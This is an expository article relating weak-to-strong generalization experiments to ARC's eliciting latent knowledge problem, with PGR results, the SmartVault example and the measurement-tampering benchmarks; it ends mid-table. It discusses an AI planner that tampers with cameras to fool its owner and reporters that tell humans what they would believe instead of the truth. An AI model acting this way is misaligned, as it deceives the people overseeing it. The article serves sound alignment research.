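# Weak-to-strong generalization as an average-case version of eliciting latent knowledge

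## The two problems and their shared vocabulary

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train a machine-learning model to answer questions with what it knows, including questions whose answers no human can check. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

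In 2023, a team at OpenAI trained capable language models on answers from less capable ones, mistakes included. The capable model usually ended up more accurate than its teacher, a result the team called weak-to-strong generalization. The experiment is a small-scale stand-in for a situation that alignment researchers expect, in which people train AI systems that know more than they do.

Both lines of work aim to get a model to use its own knowledge when its teachers know less, but they judge success differently. ARC rejects a training strategy as soon as someone describes one plausible situation in which it fails, while weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy averaged over chosen tasks. In that sense, weak-to-strong training is an average-case version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). How far a good experimental result counts as progress on ELK is an open question.

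### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The core of this AI system is the *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the system took those actions. A *planner* searches over many action sequences, scores the predicted footage for each with another model trained to predict how human viewers would rate it, and picks the sequence with the highest score.

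Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the viewers can judge them only by the footage. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the picture shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The planner can select such sequences because it searches for footage that looks good.

The owner could install more cameras. ARC thought this sensible but unsatisfying, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because ARC wanted to avoid a world in which powerful systems search for plans that fool their owners.

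To correctly predict what a tampered camera will record, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. The knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only footage, and the footage looks normal.

ARC proposes that developers add a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter truthfully answered "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

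The reporter is hard to train because people would often give wrong answers about complicated plans. They can answer reliably about simple plans, so the natural first strategy is to let a weak AI run the actuators in scenes where people can follow everything that happens, and to train the reporter on their answers. Some of those scenes can include tampering, if it is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The developers then hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully once a stronger system runs the vault.

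### Direct translator and human simulator

ARC tested this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Once some variables are known, such as the actions and the footage so far, the net gives probabilities for all the others. The two nets can have different variables. A person may have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The predictor may have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

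ARC wants a reporter it calls the *direct translator*. After the predictor has inferred what is happening, this reporter converts the predictor's variables into the human ones and answers from those. The conversion is easy for the diamond. The reporter goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and looks up which human description covers that point.

Training might instead produce a *human simulator*. This reporter takes from the predictor only what a human viewer would see, which is the early footage, the actions and the forecast footage. It then simulates the human's reasoning about that material and gives the conclusion the human would reach. Its answers can therefore differ from the direct translator's, which match what a person ought to believe given everything in the predictor's computation.

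Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows it and no viewer could tell. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The direct translator finds the theft in the predictor's variables and answers no. The human simulator works from the footage, which shows nothing wrong, and answers yes. If the owner relies on a human simulator, the planner can again score well by tampering with the camera.

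If the tampering is crude, however, a viewer would notice and say that the diamond is gone, and both reporters answer no. In every training example, the viewer can likewise tell what happened. The two reporters therefore give identical answers throughout training and have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The data don't favor either reporter, and ARC did not claim to know which one training would find.

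All this assumes that the human answers are flawless. Even one wrong answer makes training favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake, over the direct translator, which does not. Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem mostly in an appendix. In weak-to-strong experiments it is present from the start, because the labels come from a model that is often wrong.

### The weak-to-strong protocol

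Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began with how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. The method depends on raters who can tell good responses from bad. A future superhuman model might write a million lines of intricate code, and its raters could not tell whether the code is safe to run. Researchers in 2023 could hardly study that situation directly, so the OpenAI team built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman model.

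The team placed ELK among the related problems and described its own setting as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK". It was proposing a way to run experiments, not claiming that weak-to-strong training solves ELK, and it called the training methods it tried proofs of concept.

For any task with known answers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Make a weak supervisor.** The experimenter takes a small pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on the task, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on correct labels. Its accuracy afterwards is the weak score.
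2. **Label new data with it.** The weak supervisor predicts answers for examples that it did not train on. These predictions are the weak labels, and nobody corrects them.
3. **Train the strong student.** The experimenter fine-tunes a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. Doing this with no further safeguards is what the literature calls naive fine-tuning.
4. **Train the strong ceiling.** A second copy of the same large model gets correct labels instead. Its score is the most that the experimenter expects from the student.

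The comparison with ELK depends heavily on the ceiling. Burns and colleagues wrote that, intuitively, the ceiling should correspond to "everything the strong model knows", which makes a test score the proxy for the model's knowledge. The experimenters have the correct labels needed to produce that score only because they chose tasks that people can already solve.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

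$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling, though it occasionally falls below 0 or above 1.

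Training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, so a PGR near 0 would be unsurprising. The OpenAI team hoped for more because pretraining has already given the large model most of what the task needs. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked for. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the model's abilities the task calls for.

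### The naive results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team ran the procedure on three kinds of task, and the results varied so much by task type that a single summary figure would be misleading.

The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The paper's headline figure is that the student typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) supervised GPT-4. In the detailed results, however, the median PGR across datasets was about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students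 it was often above 0.5.

In the chess task, the model had to name the best move in a puzzle position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a fixed supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap. This is the opposite of the trend on language tasks, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise much stronger systems.

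Students did worst on reward modeling, the closest of the three tasks to how developers align models. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human would prefer, and developers use its predictions as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback. On OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. The team concluded that naive human supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems. It also tried some remedies, including an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions.

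### Replications on newer models

Later work with openly available models confirms that students tend to beat their supervisors, but it does not support any one figure for how much of the performance gap they recover.

EleutherAI, an open-model research group, had Qwen1.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) supervise Llama 3 8B (8 billion) and saw consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests 12 pairs of models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. On average the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46. That is close to OpenAI's "about half", but these students trained with the confidence loss, so the figure doesn't measure naive fine-tuning alone.

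Averages like these hide wide variation between datasets. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) ran OpenAI's published code with the actual GPT-2 as supervisor and Qwen-14B, a model from 2023, as student. Naive fine-tuning recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ, a set of science questions, 21% on CosmosQA, a commonsense reading set, and 4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

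The highest values come from *Trust Functions*, in which Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families on multiple-choice knowledge questions and chess puzzles. They use a different measure of recovery, but their scores for the supervisor, naive student and ceiling are enough to compute PGR. The table shows their largest students alongside the three results with GPT-2.

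| Experiment | Supervisor and student | Task | Weak score | Student score | Ceiling score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 0.46 |
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 0.21 |
| Lang and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 0.04 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | Knowledge questions | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 |
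| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | Knowledge questions | 43.1 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | Chess puzzles | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 0.38 |

The PGR values of 0.83 and 0.97 on knowledge questions mostly reflect the student's existing ability and the supervisor's low score, rather than a large advance on 2023. OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% on those questions before training on any weak labels. Training on them added 0.9 points, while correct labels would have added 7.4. The supervisor had no fine-tuning on the task, so its score was low and the gap to be recovered was wide. PGR does not account for the student's starting score, so it counts ability the student already had as recovered performance. This objection does not apply to the chess results, because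 every model scored zero there before training. Those results are as mixed as OpenAI's were, with one model family near the ceiling and the other well short of it.

The newer evidence on reward modeling is harder to interpret. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen3 students naively on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On test data from the same source as the training data, the student beat its supervisor in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The PGR values range from −0.89 to about 10, largely because the formula divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which can be very small. For example, a Qwen3 student trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data beat its supervisor by only 0.45 points but had a PGR of 1.73, because the supervisor and ceiling were only about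 a quarter of a point apart. When the gap is that small, a trivial difference in accuracy can produce a very high or very low PGR, so readers need the raw scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling to judge which results are meaningful.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose two models with a substantial gap between them, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. Two of them, working at Anthropic, tuned four established methods by hand on chat preferences, including ordinary training on weak labels. The best method reached a PGR of 23% on a test set that mixed familiar and unfamiliar sources. This is somewhat above the 10% that OpenAI reported for naive fine-tuning, but it took seven days of tuning, and the models and data differ too much for the comparison to mean much.

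## How weak-to-strong training maps onto choosing a reporter

Copying the supervisor's answers is the weak-to-strong version of human simulation, and Burns and colleagues equate the two in a footnote. The student they hope for, which answers from its own knowledge, corresponds to the direct translator. A student that scores above its supervisor has not copied every answer, because an exact copy would get the same score. The other roles match less exactly, and some parts of the SmartVault have no counterpart in the experiments.

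### Which part plays which role

| In ELK | In weak-to-strong training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Human who labels the training scenes | Weak supervisor | ARC mostly assumes correct labels; the supervisor is often wrong |
| Predictor | Pretrained student, before fine-tuning | The student predicts text instead of camera footage |
| Reporter | Fine-tuned student | A reporter is an added output; fine-tuning alters the whole model |
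| Human simulator | Student that reproduces the supervisor's answers, errors included | The student copies a small model, not a person |
| Direct translator | Student that performs like the strong ceiling | The ceiling is a score, not a way of computing answers |
| Scenes that no human can judge | Test questions that the supervisor gets wrong | The student has trained on similar questions |
| Planner | None | Nobody searches for inputs that fool the student |
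| None | Experimenter who holds the correct answers | In ELK nobody has them for the hard cases |

The change from footage to text matters little. Christiano and colleagues chose a camera model because it was the simplest case, and they write that the problem carries over almost word for word to any system that has learned something useful through gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss. The labellers are also in similar positions. The human in the SmartVault sees the same footage and actions as the predictor, but makes mistakes by failing to work out what they imply. Likewise, a small model reads the same question as the large one but gets less out of it.

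The reporter is a looser match. ARC's formal statement requires a model that does its original task about as well and as fast as before and can also answer questions. Weak-to-strong fine-tuning turns the predictor into a model that answers questions, but doesn't require it to stay good at predicting text. Burns and colleagues also tried a variant closer to ARC's design, freezing the pretrained model and training only a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With correct labels, probes averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks and fine-tuning reached 82%, so the estimate of everything the strong model knows depended on the choice of reporter.

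The ceiling is an even less exact stand-in for the direct translator, because it is only a level of accuracy. Training on correct labels may teach the model something it did not know, or fail to bring out something it did. The correct labels in these datasets also come mostly from people, so the ceiling model is in the same position as the reporter in ARC's baseline strategy, which trains on questions that people answer correctly. A PGR of 1 therefore rules out full imitation of the small model, but a model that simulates competent human annotators could reach it just as a direct translator could.

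Weak-to-strong experiments are a less demanding test because they have no planner. The SmartVault's planner can search for the rare plans that a flawed reporter wrongly approves, while weak-to-strong experiments mostly test the student on ordinary examples from the same dataset. The closest equivalent to a planner would be reinforcement learning with the student as the reward model, which Burns and colleagues left to future work.

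### Why a perfect fit to the labels is imitation

Let $w(x)$ be the supervisor's answer to question $x$ and $f(x)$ the student's. Naive training tries to reduce the average mismatch between them:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x), w(x))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single question. If the labels are plain answers, the loss is lowest when student and supervisor agree, so no student can have a lower loss than $f = w$.

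The same holds when the labels are probabilities, as in OpenAI's language tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the formula splits into two parts:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(w(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(w(x)\,\|\,f(x))\big]$$

The entropy term $H$ is the supervisor's uncertainty, which the student cannot change. The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The formula does not include the correct answers.

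Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A student that answers all 1,000 correctly disagrees with 200 of the labels, so it scores 80% against them. Because training measures only agreement with the labels, it favors a student that copies the supervisor and scores 100%.

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, naive training should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. This assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's function and that training continues until the loss is as low as possible. A larger model may not be able to reproduce a smaller one exactly, but a large enough student should at least come close.

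Real experiments stop well before this limit. They make only a few passes through a finite set of labels, so the student moves only part of the way from its pretrained behavior to imitating the supervisor. What it learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data. A well-pretrained student may need only a small adjustment to answer correctly, while learning the supervisor's mistakes takes longer.

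The training curves fit this account. On ChatGPT preference data, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and by about 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so stopping there helps diagnose the problem but isn't a usable method. In another experiment, the OpenAI team made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt, and the average PGR of naive training fell to 0.002. The student's usual advantage thus depends on the truth being easier for it to learn than the supervisor's answers, and the loss doesn't guarantee that.

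### Labels with and without errors

ARC's main analysis assumes flawless labels, which the direct translator and the human simulator fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore spend much of their report on regularizers, extra terms in the loss that penalize some property of the reporter, such as its complexity or computing time. They hoped to find one that would penalize the simulator more, so that training would favor the translator.

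Weak-to-strong labels break the tie the other way. A rough formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are $N$ training questions and the labeller is systematically wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. Each wrong label costs a truthful reporter an extra loss $c$, which an imitator avoids. Let $B$ be the head start, in the same units, that inductive bias or a regularizer gives the truthful reporter. The truthful reporter wins only if

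$$N\varepsilon c < B$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, any head start is enough, however large the dataset. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the left side grows with the amount of data until training favors imitation, as in the unlimited-data result. The formula is crude because it treats training as a choice between two finished reporters, but it applies to both problems.

Only systematic errors count towards $\varepsilon$. If labels were wrong at random, nothing in the question could predict which ones were wrong, and as long as most were right, the best guess at each label would still be the correct answer. A trained model normally gives the same prediction each time it gets the same question, so a capable enough student could in principle learn all of that model's errors.

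Christiano and colleagues argue similarly, in their appendix on data errors, that a training method favoring the direct translator when the data are perfect will still favor it when the data contain a few mistakes. They call this tolerance a margin of error. A method that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If a method needs a billion labels, the error rate has to be around one in a billion, which they thought careful labellers might achieve on questions they are confident about.

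The appendix describes several ways to reach such rates. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary human choices would not count against the direct translator. They could train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, and drop any question the person then becomes unsure about. If only a handful of labels make training favor the simulator, those labels should have an unusually large influence on the reporter, which would help developers find them and then check or discard them.

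These remedies suit a dataset with few errors. A supervisor with 75% accuracy mislabels 2,500 of 10,000 examples, far too many to treat as outliers. ARC also warns against letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, because the predictor may already contain a model of human behavior that the reporter could reuse. Fine-tuning shares all the parameters, although today's students may not already contain a model of their supervisor.

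ARC set label errors aside partly because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data. Others had put more weight on these errors. According to Christiano and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the problem earlier, expected trouble for sufficiently powerful AI because the best predictor of the labels would always model the person giving them. Weak-to-strong experiments are closer to his version of the problem than to ARC's.

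Burns and colleagues' experiments on what they call easy-to-hard generalization bear on this reason. In these, a model trains on correct labels for easy examples only and is then tested on harder ones, much as in ARC's baseline strategy. They describe this as a covariate shift, meaning that the questions change between training and testing while the rule for answering them stays the same. Their main experiments are more like a concept shift with added noise, where the training labels follow a different rule from the intended one. They did not claim to know which setup is more relevant to superhuman models.

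In the chess version, the team measured difficulty by the puzzles' Elo ratings, which reflect how hard people find them. Models trained only on easy puzzles, even those rated 800 or below, did well on the test set as a whole. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about the same as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. They may have learned to play like someone who can solve only easy puzzles, or they may have lacked practice on hard ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. On the language tasks, accuracy generally improved when the training set included harder examples, even though every label was correct and the number of examples stayed the same.

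Each problem is therefore harder in one respect. Weak-to-strong training uses worse labels, and a method has to overcome a large, consistent reward for copying them. In ELK, the reporter faces a harder test because it must answer truthfully about situations nobody could label for training. An ELK solution that needs nearly perfect labels, as ARC's might, could still fail a weak-to-strong experiment.

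### The builder and the breaker

ARC evaluates training strategies on paper, in a game between a builder, who proposes them, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a round as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the human might reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
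4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent, and ask for more detail.

If the objection to the counterexample holds, the breaker needs a new one; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. A counterexample has to be possible, but not likely. A strategy is rejected if it fails on a predictor that is one large Bayes net, even though nobody expects a real predictor to be one.

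In one round, the builder suggests getting better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label the scenes truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who considers only three other flaws will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this viewer now gets training examples wrong.

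The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which checks the footage and actions for all hundred flaws. This simulator fits the operator's labels but still reasons only with human concepts. If the SmartVault later corrupts the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulator will report that all is well. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the training data don't favor it over the simulator, so the strategy fails.

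For such a counterexample to be valid, it has to meet three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that clarifies the terms.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** Swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case of theft. Replacing its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, and the breaker may not use it.
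- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on human judgment. One informal criterion is that a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact, and this tracking helps the model do better at its training task.

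Naive weak-to-strong training fails quickly in this game because the breaker can describe a student that can model its supervisor closely, and the loss will then favor imitation. The conditions also help sort students' errors in experiments. A wrong answer to a science question is a candidate for an ELK failure if the ceiling model gets it right, though the ceiling model may have learned the answer from its labels. Reward modeling fits the conditions poorly because the correct label is whatever a human preferred, so a perfect simulator of that human would always be right.

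### From "for every" to "on average"

The two standards can now be written side by side. Let $T$ be a training strategy, $M$ a predictor, $Q$ a question and $x$ a situation. Let $\text{bad}_T(M,Q,x)$ equal 1 if the reporter gives an answer that $M$ unambiguously knows to be worse than another, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case standard is

$$\text{for every } M,\ \text{every } Q,\ \text{every } x:\quad \text{bad}_T(M,Q,x) = 0$$

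where $M$ ranges over the predictors that training might plausibly produce and $Q$ over the questions with unambiguous answers. Weak-to-strong papers instead report something like

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PGR}_T(w_i, s_i, t_i)$$

for $n$ experiments, each with a supervisor $w_i$, a student $s_i$ and a task $t_i$. Some report the median instead of the mean.

Weak-to-strong training replaces ARC's "every predictor" with a selection of model pairs. The language models that Burns and colleagues used all share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, so an average over them gives no weight to a predictor that reasons in some unfamiliar way. For ARC, one plausible predictor of that kind can be enough to reject a training method.

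Weak-to-strong experiments replace ELK's "every question" with a list of tasks. The ten lowest results among OpenAI's 22 language datasets could all drop to zero without changing the median. Results for individual datasets show failures that the median hides, but only on the tasks that someone chose to test.

ARC's standard covers "every situation", whereas each PGR value is based on average accuracy over test questions, even before anyone averages over models or tasks. For example, a test might have 10,000 questions, ten of which concern well-hidden tampering, with a supervisor at 70% accuracy and a ceiling at 90%. A student that would otherwise match the ceiling but gets those ten wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and its PGR falls from 1 to 0.995. If it knew about the tampering, it has failed by ARC's standard.

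A test score is stricter than ELK in one way, because it counts every mistake, while ELK doesn't count mistakes that come from ignorance. PGR allows for ignorance by comparing the student's overall score with the ceiling model's, but it doesn't compare their answers to individual questions. Suppose both models score 90% but miss entirely different questions. PGR is 1, yet the student misses a tenth of the questions, all of which the same pretrained model can answer correctly after different training.

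## Checking how closely a test set-up resembles the real problem

An average PGR is evidence about ELK only if the test tasks share the features that make ELK hard. Standard weak-to-strong test sets lack several of these features, mainly because experimenters need tasks they can score. Most of these differences make the task easier for the student and so inflate the results, though some could raise or lower them. Experimenters can check for several of these differences before training a student on weak labels.

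### Pretraining leakage

Language models learn from human-written text that already contains human-level answers to many kinds of test question. A student model that has seen such answers needs very little from its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They thought it highly likely that the pretraining data of their GPT-4-series models included, in some form, simple science questions like those in SciQ.

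A superhuman model might learn things that nobody ever wrote down, through prediction or trial and error. The OpenAI team expected such knowledge to be harder to elicit, so leakage probably makes current PGR values too high.

The simplest check is to score the student before it sees any weak labels, both with a plain prompt and with a few worked examples. On seven of OpenAI's language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Prompting was therefore enough to elicit most of what those tasks required. Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but had not tested this.

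In the chess task, the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could play reasonable moves without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors were worse at the puzzles after fine-tuning than before. PGR can still be positive in such cases because its formula leaves out the student's score before fine-tuning.

The student's score before training doesn't settle whether there was leakage, because the model may do well by working the task out from related knowledge, or do badly because it doesn't recognize the format. Writing new test questions only stops the student from relying on memorized answers, since it has still seen people answer questions of that kind. Removing leakage altogether requires a student whose pretraining data contain no answers to the task.

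### A vision experiment without leakage

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs. The team froze each DINO network, trained a linear probe on its activations to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested the probe on 10,000 other photographs. To estimate the ceiling on performance, the team trained a probe on correct labels instead.

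| Student | Weak score | Student score | Ceiling score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet even though their pretraining included no category labels, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on leakage. But the experiment cannot show how much leakage inflates the language results, because its models, task and supervisor all differ from those in the language experiments.

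As in ELK, the students in OpenAI's vision experiment were pretrained on something other than human text, unlike those in the language experiments. The probe is also a separate reporter attached to an unchanged network, which is true of only some of the language experiments.

The set-up still lacks other features of the real problem. People chose the ImageNet categories and can check most answers by looking at the picture. Each question concerns a single photograph, and nobody searches for photographs that would fool the probe. The students had also never seen anyone's labels, so unlike a future model trained on human data, they had little chance to learn how a labeler thinks.

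The ViT-B/8's own features probably also match human categories fairly well, since a linear probe on them reached 74.9% accuracy when trained with correct labels.

### Tasks phrased in human concepts

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model reasons with and those humans use. In a mild example, the SmartVault predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while its owner thinks about "the diamond". Christiano and colleagues also imagined an AI that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual person wants. They worried most about messy mismatches, where parts of the model's computation don't correspond to any concept a person would recognize. In 2021 they could not say whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

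A mismatch matters because it makes the direct translator more complicated. Suppose the owner asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs a progressively longer chain of definitions to get back to people. The human simulator needs only a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size however much the predictor's concepts differ from ours. The direct translator's advantage, $B$ in the earlier formula, can therefore shrink to zero.

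In standard weak-to-strong tasks, the student's head start is probably close to its largest, because the student has already learned the relevant concepts from human writing. It judges, for example, whether a review is positive or whether an answer to a science question is right. This head start biases the results upward.

A rough check is to freeze the student and see how easily a simple probe can learn the concept from correct labels. In the OpenAI experiments, such probes averaged 72% accuracy, ten points below fine-tuning on correct labels. When the team first fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the probes' average rose to 78%, so even flawed labels had made the right concept easier to read. A gap between probing and fine-tuning only hints at a mismatch with the real problem, because the model may hold the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot use, or fine-tuning may have taught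 it something new.

A better test would create the mismatch on purpose. An experimenter could train a predictor on a simulated world described in fine physical detail, then ask about ordinary objects that the description never names. The experimenter could widen the mismatch step by step by making the description finer while keeping the questions the same. If the weakly supervised student got worse while the same model trained on correct labels did not, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

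### What the model predicts, and who knows the answers

The SmartVault's predictor is trained to forecast camera footage, which it can do well only if it keeps track of tampering. Language-model students are trained to forecast human text, and this difference could bias a test in either direction. Text contains human vocabulary and many examples of true answers, which makes a truthful reporter easier to learn. It also contains a great deal about what people believe, which would make a human simulator easier to learn if the supervisor were a person. The supervisor in these experiments is usually a small model, so training on text helps the student report truthfully but does less to help it imitate the supervisor's errors. The results are therefore probably too optimistic.

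An experimenter can restore this feature by using a model trained to predict measurements and confirming that it predicts them well when they are misleading. If it does not, there is little reason to think it knows about the tampering.

People could also answer most standard test questions correctly, so even a PGR of 1 doesn't rule out that the model is simulating competent humans. Researchers use such questions because, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they cannot measure progress on questions that defeat human experts without another source of correct answers.

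Sometimes the correct answers can come from a source other than human judgment, such as a calculation, a written record or a later event. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests models on predicting bloggers' genders from their posts, a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. Prompting a model with weak human labels failed to bring out its full ability, and so did commercial post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. A student that only simulated human readers would do badly on this task, so a high score would be better evidence of direct translation than a high score on SciQ. There could still be leakage, however, because text on the web often identifies its author.

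### Short questions and no search

OpenAI's language tasks are all yes-or-no questions, as is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The material to be judged is less similar, since a test question usually concerns a sentence or a short passage, while a plan for the SmartVault may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Each student model is also trained on one kind of question, whereas ARC wants a reporter that can answer many.

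Short tasks probably make the results look better, but there is little evidence about how much. Chess was the only one of OpenAI's three settings in which the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing between two, and PGR there was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. But chess differs from the language tasks in too many other ways to attribute the low PGR to the form of the answer. A cleaner test would keep the subject the same and vary only the length of the input or the form of the answer.

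Leaving out a planner also biases results upward. An experimenter could test for this by running the reinforcement learning that the OpenAI team left to future work, with the student as the reward model, and then checking the trained model's outputs against correct labels.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets that are closer to the SmartVault. Each example has a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer hidden from the detection methods. Measurement tampering means interfering with the measurements so that they all show success when the desired outcome has not happened.

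The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs that simulate a vault. Each program puts a diamond in a list, then runs code from a "protector" and a "robber" that may remove it. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its printed description. In one case, the protector rewrites the functions behind the shininess and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

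The examples come in two sets. The measurements are always right in the trusted set, which is like the scenes in ARC's baseline strategy that people can fully understand. In the untrusted set, the measurements can be wrong. When all of an example's measurements are positive, it is a *real positive* if the good outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not.

A method starts from a pretrained language model and can train it to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. It must then separate real positives from fake ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive is rated higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

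The table describes the four training sets. Its last column also gives an AUROC, but for the model's predictions of the individual measurements, which is the check suggested above.

| Dataset | Question | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Measurement prediction |
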